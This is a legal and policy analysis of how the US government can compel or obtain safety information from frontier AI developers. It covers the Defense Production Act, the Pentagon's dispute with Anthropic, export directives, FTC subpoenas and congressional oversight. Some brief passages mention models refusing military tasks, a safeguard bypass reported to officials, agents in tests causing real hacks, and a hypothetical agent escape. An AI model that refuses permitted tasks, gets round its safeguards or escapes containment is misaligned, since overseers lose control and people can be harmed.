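Quarterly reports fit the wording of section 705, which provides for mandatory record-keeping and for regulations. Both suggest something more lasting than a single questionnaire.

The Act's broad definition of national defense also helps the government, because it covers critical infrastructure, which can be "cyber-based". The government could argue that it can't protect a power grid without knowing which models can attack one.

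Presidents have interpreted the Act's definition of "national defense" broadly. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. These projects are weaker support for AI reporting than they may seem, because the definition mentions energy production but not AI.

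The military's reliance on AI gives the government a stronger argument. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defense and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and defense contractors build them into their own products. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. If soldiers depend on a model, the government has an obvious defense interest in whether it works reliably and whether foreign spies could steal its weights.

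The government could also cite the 2024 survey, which at least some companies answered, and note that Congress has extended the DPA three times since then without barring its use for AI. When Congress renews a law unchanged, courts sometimes infer that it approves of an agency's settled reading of that law. But a single survey under a revoked order is hardly a settled reading, and each extension was short and part of a much larger bill.

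### The case against

Critics respond that Congress wrote the DPA to make sure the country can produce what its defense requires. Mehra (2025) makes this argument most fully in *Executive Orders on AI*, written for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. The President's demands under section 705 must help enforce or administer the Act, but the AI reports supported no priority order, loan or purchase, and AI was not in short supply. Mehra suspects the reports were really meant to prepare for future regulation.

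The 2003 amendment, which allows studies of whether industry can support the national defense, only partly resolves this objection. Such a study would naturally cover how many chips a developer has, or how quickly it could adapt a model for the Army. But whether the model would help a criminal make a virus is a question about the danger of a product. The government could reply that a military buyer needs to know about those dangers, but that argument is stronger for models the military uses than for others.

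Quarterly reporting with no end date also looks more like regulating an industry than studying it. In late 2023 Cathy McMorris Rodgers, then the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said Biden's order "moves us into a permission based approval process", according to Axios. Saif Khan, a Commerce official, replied that it was "really just an information gathering exercise". The order gave Commerce no power to stop a release, so Khan was right about the text. But an agency that knows about a training run months in advance can put informal pressure on the developer, so McMorris Rodgers had some reason to worry. Senator Mike Rounds did not doubt Biden's intentions but said his fellow Republicans would prefer legislation.

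Free-market groups objected more strongly. In *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*, the National Taxpayers Union called the order a "backdoor licensing regime" and saw very little connection between AI and national defense. It argued that the feared dangers were remote because a $5 million prize was still available for a model that could match a Math Olympiad gold medalist. That evidence is now outdated, since a Google DeepMind model reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

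The group's worry that the Act can be interpreted too broadly has held up better. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, that administrations of both parties have used the Act to subsidize favored industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense".

Mehra's argument is weaker on the purpose of the 2023 order. Mehra treats the reports as a response to concerns such as discrimination and job losses, which come from the order's introduction and general principles. The reporting section itself covered the security of model weights, biological weapons and hacking, which are much closer to national defense.

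Mehra also accepts that a president could use the DPA to require developers to disclose security vulnerabilities that foreign adversaries might exploit, or to evaluate whether their models can counter cyberattacks on defense networks. Such an order would need a concrete connection to defense, a specific threat and a tangible defense need. A careful president could probably meet those conditions for some AI reports, but not for everything the government might want to know about AI.

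### How recent Supreme Court rulings affect the argument

Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency claiming unusually broad power over a matter of great economic or political importance must show that Congress clearly authorized it. Mehra thinks the doctrine could apply to AI reporting because compliance might be expensive and state legislatures are debating AI, but gives no estimate of the cost. Commerce's proposed rule would have covered few companies, and filling in forms would be a small expense for developers that spend billions on computing power. A judge who focused on AI's political importance might still apply the doctrine.

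In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency economic powers law did not authorize the President's tariffs. The government had relied on the law's power to "regulate" imports, but the law did not mention tariffs. *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the decision as an application of the major questions doctrine, but only three of the six justices in the majority relied on it. The other three reached the same result by ordinary interpretation.

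After the tariff ruling, presidents who claim large powers from general statutory language risk losing in court. That risk is lower for AI reporting because section 705 specifically mentions reports. It would be higher if a president used the section to make developers get permission before releasing a model, since the text doesn't mention permission.

*Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) also helps developers somewhat. Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, but now they must decide for themselves what it means. A judge would therefore owe Commerce no deference on whether safety reports help to "administer" the DPA. But the Court also recognized that Congress can give an agency discretion with words such as "appropriate", and Section 705 includes both that word and "in his discretion". If a court decided that the subject fell within the Act,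 the President would still have considerable freedom to choose which reports to require.

### Compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court gave businesses less protection against some disclosure requirements. A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and Ohio wanted him to add that they might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its own services if the requirement reasonably serves a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception, and is not too burdensome.

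In *National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*, 2018), the Court refused to apply this lenient test to a California law. The law required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about state-funded services, including abortion. The Court reasoned that the notice did not concern the clinics' own services and that abortion is a controversial subject.

The date of a training run and a model's score on a test are facts about the developer's own product. A requirement to estimate the chance that the model will cause a catastrophe would be more vulnerable to legal challenge, because experts disagree about that chance and the developer would have to express an opinion. The government can avoid most of this legal problem by asking for dates, scores and existing documents.

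It also replies that a confidential report does not make the company say anything to the public. The D.C. Circuit accepted a similar argument in *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), about an investment firm that had to report its holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The court stressed that the agency was the firm's only audience.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, was less receptive in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024). California had required online businesses to write reports on how their services might harm children. The court held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential, because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject and try to reduce children's exposure to lawful content. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all headquartered in California, so a challenge to AI reporting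 could easily end up in that court.

Public reports are even riskier for the government. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit sided with the social media company X against a law that made platforms report to the state how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation. The state would then publish the reports. A developer could make a similar argument against publishing how it trains a model to discuss politics, but it would have more trouble objecting to publishing the number of people with access to its model weights.

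### Unreasonable search

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses from unreasonable searches but gives them little protection from a focused request for records. In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered salt producers to report on how they were complying with an earlier order. The Supreme Court upheld the demand even though the agency did not suspect a particular violation. An agency may require information if the inquiry is within its authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant.

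A request for the dates and results of a model's biology tests would easily meet the last two conditions, but a request for "all records about safety" might not. Even a precise demand would fail the first condition if it fell outside section 705 of the DPA.

Developers could also cite *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles let police inspect hotel guest records on demand and made refusal a crime. The Court struck down the rule because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced a penalty. Section 705 also carries criminal penalties for willful refusal, so a developer prosecuted for ignoring a survey could raise the same objection.

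If a company refuses to answer a survey, the government can issue a subpoena, let the company object before a judge, and seek penalties only if the company defies the judge's order. A surprise inspection of a data center is harder to justify. The Supreme Court has generally required consent or a warrant to inspect the private areas of a business, with exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, such as gun dealing and mining, that do not include AI development.

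### Taking of trade secrets

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The Court found that the agency's use or disclosure of data submitted between 1972 and 1978 could be a taking, because the law then in force guaranteed the data's protection. It found no taking for data submitted later, because the law by then stated what the agency could do with the data, and Monsanto submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell its products.

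The government can't easily use the second part of that reasoning against an AI developer, because a company that answers a DPA survey gets no license in return and faces penalties for refusing. The government's better reply is that it takes nothing if it reads the information and keeps it secret, since the developer can still use the secret and keep it from rivals.

Publishing a trade secret could destroy its value. Massachusetts tried to make tobacco companies submit the ingredients of each brand for possible publication, and a federal appeals court ruled against the state in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). An AI developer would have a similar claim if the government published its training methods, and section 705's promise of confidentiality would strengthen it. The government would answer that section 705 also gives companies notice that the President may release information when secrecy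 would harm the national defense. Even if the developer won, it might receive money rather than an order blocking the release, because under *Monsanto* courts should not block a taking for public use when the owner can sue for compensation.

### Four demands, from easy to hard

Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends four confidential demands to Larkfield AI, the invented developer.

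| Demand | What BIS wants | Likely result in court |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of a training run | Whether Larkfield plans to use more than 10^26 operations on one model in the next six months | BIS probably wins |
| Existing test results | Scores, dates and methods of tests Larkfield has already run on biological weapons and hacking | BIS probably wins if it explains the link to defense |
| New tests | Larkfield's results on 500 hacking problems written by the government, with the model's safeguards switched off | Uncertain |
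| Model weights | A complete copy for a government laboratory | BIS probably loses |

The notice requirement is the easiest to defend because it resembles asking a factory about its production plans. Larkfield could argue that BIS has no order or loan to administer. BIS could reply that it is studying which companies could supply the military with advanced models and how much computing power they will have. Larkfield's notice would fit in an email, contain no opinion and remain confidential.

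Larkfield already has its test results, so providing them would take little effort, but the demand needs a clearer connection to defense. Results on attacking power grids have that connection, but a court might become suspicious of the whole survey if BIS also asked for unrelated results, such as whether the model gives bad dietary advice. BIS would also be wise to request the original results rather than Larkfield's opinion of how much danger they show.

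The demand for new tests is harder to justify because section 705 mentions reports, records, inspections and testimony but not experiments. BIS could argue that preparing a report often takes work, and that companies routinely calculate figures to answer its surveys. Larkfield could argue that it would have to divert engineers and chips for weeks to create information that did not exist. The ruling might depend on how much testing BIS demanded, since a judge might accept an afternoon of it but not a month.

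BIS could offer to run the tests itself on Larkfield's servers, using its power to inspect property. It might also buy the testing through a Title I priority order. Larkfield could contest either approach, but a court would probably find both more reasonable than making the company do the work without payment.

BIS would have the most trouble getting the weights. They are literally information, but inspecting property is different from keeping a copy of it. The original DPA had a separate title that let the President requisition certain property and pay for it, and Congress let that power expire in 1953. A court would be reluctant to find the same power in a section about investigations. Larkfield could also make a strong claim that the government had taken its property, and compensation might run to billions of dollars. BIS would struggle to explain why it needed a copy, because government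 testers could learn most of what they need while the weights stay on Larkfield's servers.

If BIS wanted to publish the answers, it would have a much harder time obtaining the test results. It might still be able to require notice of a training run, although Larkfield could argue that its schedule is also a trade secret.

### The Pentagon threatens Anthropic

In 2026 the Pentagon threatened a far more aggressive use of the DPA. It wanted Anthropic's models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its contractual restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. The Pentagon said it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance or for weapons that operate without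 human involvement, according to the Associated Press.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to undisputed evidence described by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He then gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might invoke the DPA to make it provide its services without the restrictions.

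The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential. On February 26 Amodei refused publicly, and the Pentagon's spokesman repeated the supply chain threat without mentioning the DPA. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. The Pentagon appears never to have issued a DPA order to the company.

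### Why an order to supply a model is different

A section 705 survey only requires a company to give the government information, while a Title I order can change what the company sells and to whom. Rozenshtein, a law professor who later filed a brief supporting Anthropic, distinguishes between the powers that Hegseth might have used. The government can clearly require a company to fill its order first for a product the company already sells. It can also require companies to accept contracts and can allocate goods and services "upon such conditions" as the President considers necessary, but presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War.

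Whether Hegseth's threat was legal would therefore have depended on what he ordered. If he had wanted the same model under different contract terms, the government could have argued that Anthropic already made the product. The court record gives that argument some support, because Anthropic limited military customers' use only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing those limits. Anthropic could have answered that the limits were part of the service and that it sold no version without them. Commerce's regulations let companies reject an order from a buyer who won't accept their regular terms of sale, though Commerce can override this. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

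An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would have been much harder to defend. The regulations normally let a company refuse to supply an item it does not make, and a retrained model looks more like a new item. The government could have pointed out that the DPA's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. Courts might still have hesitated to compel the work. In 2016, a New York magistrate judge declined to make Apple help the FBI unlock an iPhone, although the FBI relied on a much vaguer law than the DPA.

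Retraining also raises a more serious First Amendment question than reporting does. Reporting a test score reveals a fact, but a developer that has to train a model to do what it considers wrong can argue that the government is making it express values it rejects. The Supreme Court has recognized that the First Amendment protects some choices about what an algorithm displays, but it has not decided whether that protection covers training a model.

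Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told the Associated Press that the government had never used the DPA to dictate a company's terms of service or to make it produce something the company considered unsafe. His claim concerns Title I, so it does not weaken the case for surveys, which BIS runs routinely. Rozenshtein also finds it ironic that Republicans called Biden's reporting requirements overreach and a Republican administration then threatened something far more coercive.

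### The lawsuits over the supply chain designation

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. Neither court had to decide what the DPA allows.

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for Anthropic. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its authority under the procurement law. Lin cited the DPA threat as evidence, reasoning that if Hegseth had been willing to declare Anthropic essential, he was unlikely to have believed that it would sabotage its own models.

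Thayer (2026) spoke for the Trump-allied America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He agreed with Lin that national security can't end judicial review, but thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a reasonable argument for choosing another supplier, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do. It is a weaker argument for barring defense contractors from any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to the military.

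On September 25, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority held that the law does not require a bad motive, and it did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did require a bad motive, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

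On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018. The request still appeared to be pending in late November.

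Both rulings could affect a future dispute over AI reporting. Steptoe explains that the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguity in the procurement law in the government's favor because of national security. If judges treated the DPA the same way, the government might win close questions about section 705 despite *Loper Bright*. The California ruling would help a developer that received a demand soon after criticizing the administration, particularly if its competitors received none. BIS could reduce its risk of losing such a case by sending the same questions to every company above a published threshold.

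The D.C. Circuit's decision also gives developers a new reason to worry about what they report. Katsas relied partly on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude. A developer that fully described its safeguards in a confidential DPA report might fear that the Pentagon would use the description to exclude it from military contracts.

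## Other federal powers and how Congress checks the agencies that use them

A President who doubted that the Defense Production Act (DPA) covers AI reporting would have other ways to learn about a developer's models. Some depend on the developer's consent. Others are compulsory, but Congress wrote them for other purposes, such as controlling exports or protecting consumers, so each covers only part of the information an overseer might want.

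| Route | What triggers it | What the government can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | The developer agrees | Access to models before and after release | CAISI cannot demand a model or stop its release |
| Review under Executive Order 14409 | The developer volunteers a model with advanced hacking abilities | Up to 30 days of early access | Developers can stay out |
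| Procurement terms | The developer wants to sell to the government | Whatever the contract requires, such as test results | No hold over companies that don't want the business |
| Export controls | A company wants to send controlled technology abroad or share it with a foreign national | License applications and related business records | No general power to collect safety reports |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | The President declares an emergency over a threat that comes mostly from abroad | Records and sworn reports on transactions with a foreign interest | Does not cover purely domestic activity |
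| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, section 6(b) | The FTC decides to study business practices | Written answers to specific questions, under oath if the FTC requires it | Produces information, not penalties for past conduct |
| FTC Act, section 5 | The FTC suspects unfair or deceptive conduct | Documents, written answers and testimony | The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception |

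None of these routes automatically gives Congress a developer's test results.

### Testing by agreement

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to submit new models to CAISI before release, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. Early access lets testers find a problem while the developer can still fix it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the 2024 agreements did not include every frontier developer or provide for public transparency about the tests.

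In *Kicking the Tires* (May 2026), Ball and Frazier proposed a standard testing period of two or three weeks before a general release. CAISI would pass any warning to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which could help hospitals and local governments protect their systems. They thought the President probably could not force developers into such a review under the DPA, IEEPA or communications law. Developers, especially those with a reputation to lose, would still have a reason to cooperate, because they would not want to be blamed for a wave of cyberattacks after skipping a federal test.

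President Trump took a similar approach in Executive Order 14409, which he signed on June 2. An early draft would have made the review mandatory, and a later one gave the government 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It has four steps:

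1. Agencies develop a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government can choose those partners together.

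The order rules out using this process to create a mandatory license. Because the test covers only hacking, a model dangerous mainly for its knowledge of biology might never qualify. The Congressional Research Service adds that the review could miss risks if major developers declined to take part or the period was too short. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models in federal systems could also attract spies.

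### Contracts and emergency powers

An agency that buys a model can ask for much more than a member of Congress can in a letter. The contract could require test results, prompt notice of incidents and access for inspectors. For example, a July 2025 executive order on ideological bias in AI models lets vendors show compliance by disclosing evaluations or the standing instructions they give a model. It directs agencies to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

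These terms usually cover the product the government buys and might not reach a research model that a developer keeps for itself. A company can also refuse the terms, though the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic shows that refusal can have serious consequences. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the decision leaves American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

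IEEPA, a 1977 law best known for sanctions, lets the President block or regulate many dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. It also lets him require records and sworn reports about those dealings. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the law to make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finish the rule before President Biden left office.

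It would be much harder to use IEEPA to obtain the results of tests that an American developer ran on its own model in California. The Act also bars the President from restricting "informational materials", which might include a model's answers, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The Supreme Court's tariff ruling in February 2026 gave courts another reason to read the Act narrowly.

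### The June directive to Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the Commerce Department sent the company an export-control directive. The directive required Anthropic to get a license before exporting or transferring either model to a foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

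Commerce issued the Anthropic order through an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. Commerce has regularly sent such letters to stop chip sales to specific Chinese buyers. The breadth of the Anthropic order was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

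The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described, only verbally, a way around Fable's safeguards that essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. Anthropic also said that other public models could find the same flaws, and that the government had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but Commerce published no evidence that would let others judge it.

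The legal basis was also doubtful. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence users in certain countries, although its order covered nearly all foreign nationals. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Letting someone use a model may not export anything, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. Users send a prompt and receive an answer but never see the weights, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules.

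Commerce could reply that a rival can acquire some of the technology by training its own model on thousands of Fable's answers, a technique called distillation. The essay argues that this is unconvincing because the same rules let companies share compiled software with foreigners in the United States, even though an expert might reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce would have a much stronger case if a developer wanted to send the weights themselves abroad.

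The company Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the dispute ended before any court settled the question. On June 26 Commerce let a group of trusted partners use Mythos 5, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the bureau's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. The government had therefore used an export license to obtain a new safety promise in negotiations closed to the public.

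Commerce has not announced new controls on the two models since. A November BIS rule on remote access to advanced chips also formally removed a Biden-era control on exporting model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau had already said it would not enforce that control. The new rule makes chip suppliers investigate the data centers they sell to and requires monthly reports from American companies receiving chips in five countries, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Officials will learn more from this about who uses the chips, but not about how developers test their models.

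### What Congress learned about the directive

Six days after the directive, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions. Their letter, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asked for the legal authority, the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of the offices that prepared them. It also asked when officials first raised their concern with Anthropic and whether they gave the company a chance to fix the problem. The members wanted answers by June 26, a date when the models were still unavailable to the public. No reply seems to be public.

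Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee at a July hearing that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. When asked whether his bureau had analyzed the model, he said that CAISI, another part of the department, handled that work, according to S&P Global (2026). He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House about the models' guardrails.

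CAISI's assessment would therefore be the best document for a committee to request. If CAISI knew about the weakness before the launch, the committee could ask why the government waited. If CAISI did not know, the weakness might show how much a short voluntary test can miss.

Kessler also cast some doubt on how voluntary the new review is. When Representative Ami Bera asked how the government would get the next developer to come forward, Kessler said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer may well prefer 30 days of testing to the risk of another sudden letter. But the threat works only while companies believe Commerce could win in court, or are unable to wait for a ruling.

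### What the FTC can demand

Section 6(b) lets the FTC order companies to file reports on their business and practices, even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about AI investments and partnerships, and its staff published a report a year later. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to explain how they protected children who used chatbots as companions.

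The FTC could similarly ask frontier developers to list their safety commitments and submit evidence that they had kept them. It might then publish a report comparing the companies, although it could not disclose their trade secrets. Such a study would suit voluntary commitments better than many other federal powers would, but it would be slow. A company that missed the deadline would first receive a notice, and daily penalties would begin only after another 30 days.

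Section 5 is more useful when a company has already broken a promise. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that would affect their choices. Suppose Larkfield AI, the invented developer, advertises that outside experts test every model before release. If it then released one model without that testing and kept running the advertisement, the FTC would have a fairly strong case. The case would be weaker if Larkfield had made the promise only to the White House, because few customers may have known about it.

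The FTC can also act against unfair practices, even when a company has promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. However, section 5 doesn't ban every unsafe experiment. If an agent escapes during an internal test, the FTC still has to connect the escape to the company's claims or to an injury the law covers.

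The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek an order against the conduct and collect penalties if the company violates that order. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, then paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated the order.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI developers

The FTC is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over the risks that AI products pose to consumers, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The agency opened the investigation in the summer of 2026 and confirmed it on September 30.

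Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on October 15 that the FTC had sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC confirmed this to CBS News. Each subpoena was more than 50 pages long and sought records on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. An anonymous source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* said the agency also planned to question top executives and send demands to other AI companies later.

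The request for marketing materials is important because it lets the FTC compare what the companies told customers with their own incident records. A committee would also find this comparison useful and could request the records from the FTC. The FTC has clear authority to share them with committees, though its staff might worry about disrupting an open investigation.

The FTC does not appear to have sued either company or published findings since then. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, suggested in September that developers should be liable if they instruct agents in cybersecurity tests that end in real hacks. This suggests he takes the incidents seriously, but not that the FTC has evidence of deception. Ferguson also belongs to the White House's AI task force, which Engadget described as more concerned with American industry's leadership than with regulation.

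### A review framework that Congress has not seen

On August 3 the administration announced that it had finished the framework for reviewing models under Executive Order 14409, but it did not disclose the contents or say when companies would start using it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites Politico reporting that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft in late July and submitted edits. The companies under review therefore knew more about the process than most members of Congress.

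Five Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly, wrote to six senior officials the same day. In their letter, released by the U.S. Senate (2026), they complained about the Anthropic directive and about OpenAI limiting access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. They asked for an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary.

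The nine questions dealt with:

- the standards for deciding that a model poses a national security risk
- the legal authority for restricting access
- which agencies and officials make the decisions
- whether outside experts can take part in the testing
- how a company can respond to a decision or appeal it
- when the government will impose, narrow or lift restrictions
- the authority for changes to a model that officials request, including informally, and how they record those requests
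- how officials will avoid cutting off legitimate users
- whether the restrictions encourage customers to adopt Chinese models

The senators' question about requested changes may be their most revealing, because it covers deals like the one that ended the Anthropic dispute. If officials keep no written record of such requests, Congress will struggle to find out what a company agreed to and whether it complied. The senators would have learned more about whether the system works if they had asked how many models the government had reviewed, which developers had refused, and what the tests had found.

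The officials do not appear to have answered publicly. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10, after the 30 days had passed, that the White House still had not released the framework. According to NPR, the accord later that month signaled that there would be no government regulation for now.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and related records. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* describes Congress as "also in the dark" about the process. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, stressed that they disclosed little. The White House later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit,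 according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Some secrecy is reasonable because leaked test questions or detailed results could do harm. But that doesn't justify keeping Congress from knowing who decides, how a company can appeal, or how many models have been through the process.

A voluntary review can leave Congress uninformed. Suppose Larkfield gives the NSA a new model, and testers find that it can break into hospital networks. Larkfield adds a safeguard and releases the model three weeks later. Executive Order 14409 does not require the NSA or Larkfield to tell Congress about the danger or the repair. Congress would also have heard nothing if Larkfield had refused the review. Under a mandatory system, a missing report would at least show that something was wrong.

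The intelligence committees may learn more than other members, because the law requires agencies to keep them informed of intelligence activities. But the NSA could argue that testing a company's model with its consent is not an intelligence activity. Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, signed a letter asking which agencies make the decisions. This suggests that he had not received a full explanation.

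### Auditing the agencies

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, could examine the review without relying on the agencies' own account. At a committee's request, it could count the models CAISI tested, check whether the tests finished before release and assess whether the staff had the necessary skills. GAO has a legal right to most agency records and can sue for them, although the President can block a suit over certain intelligence records and internal deliberations. An audit often takes a year or more, and a developer may have replaced the model by the time it ends.

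GAO lost its best-known lawsuit of this kind, which sought to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met, including people from industry. In *Walker v. Cheney* (2002), a federal judge dismissed the case because the head of GAO had not suffered the kind of injury that would let him sue. GAO did not appeal. In a 2017 law, Congress affirmed GAO's power to sue, but a lawsuit over which AI companies helped write a secret framework could still face the same constitutional objection.

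GAO has much less power over private companies. It can subpoena their records only where a law or agreement already gives it access, so it could not demand OpenAI's test logs without one. A government contract may give it access, but only to records connected with that contract. In *Bowsher v. Merck & Co.* (1983), the Supreme Court held that GAO could inspect a drug company's direct costs under its government contracts but not its general spending on research and marketing. An AI developer could make a similar argument to protect records of how it trains and tests models for all its customers. GAO might still see whatever the developer had given CAISI, subject to any secrecy rules.

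### Spending conditions and required reports

Congress can also use the law that funds an agency to require a report from it. For example, it could withhold a tenth of CAISI's budget until the Commerce Department reported how many models CAISI had tested, how many requests developers had refused and how long each test took. This would give the department a strong reason to report on time. Congress could not make the money depend on a committee approving the report, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress generally must pass a law to control what the executive branch does.

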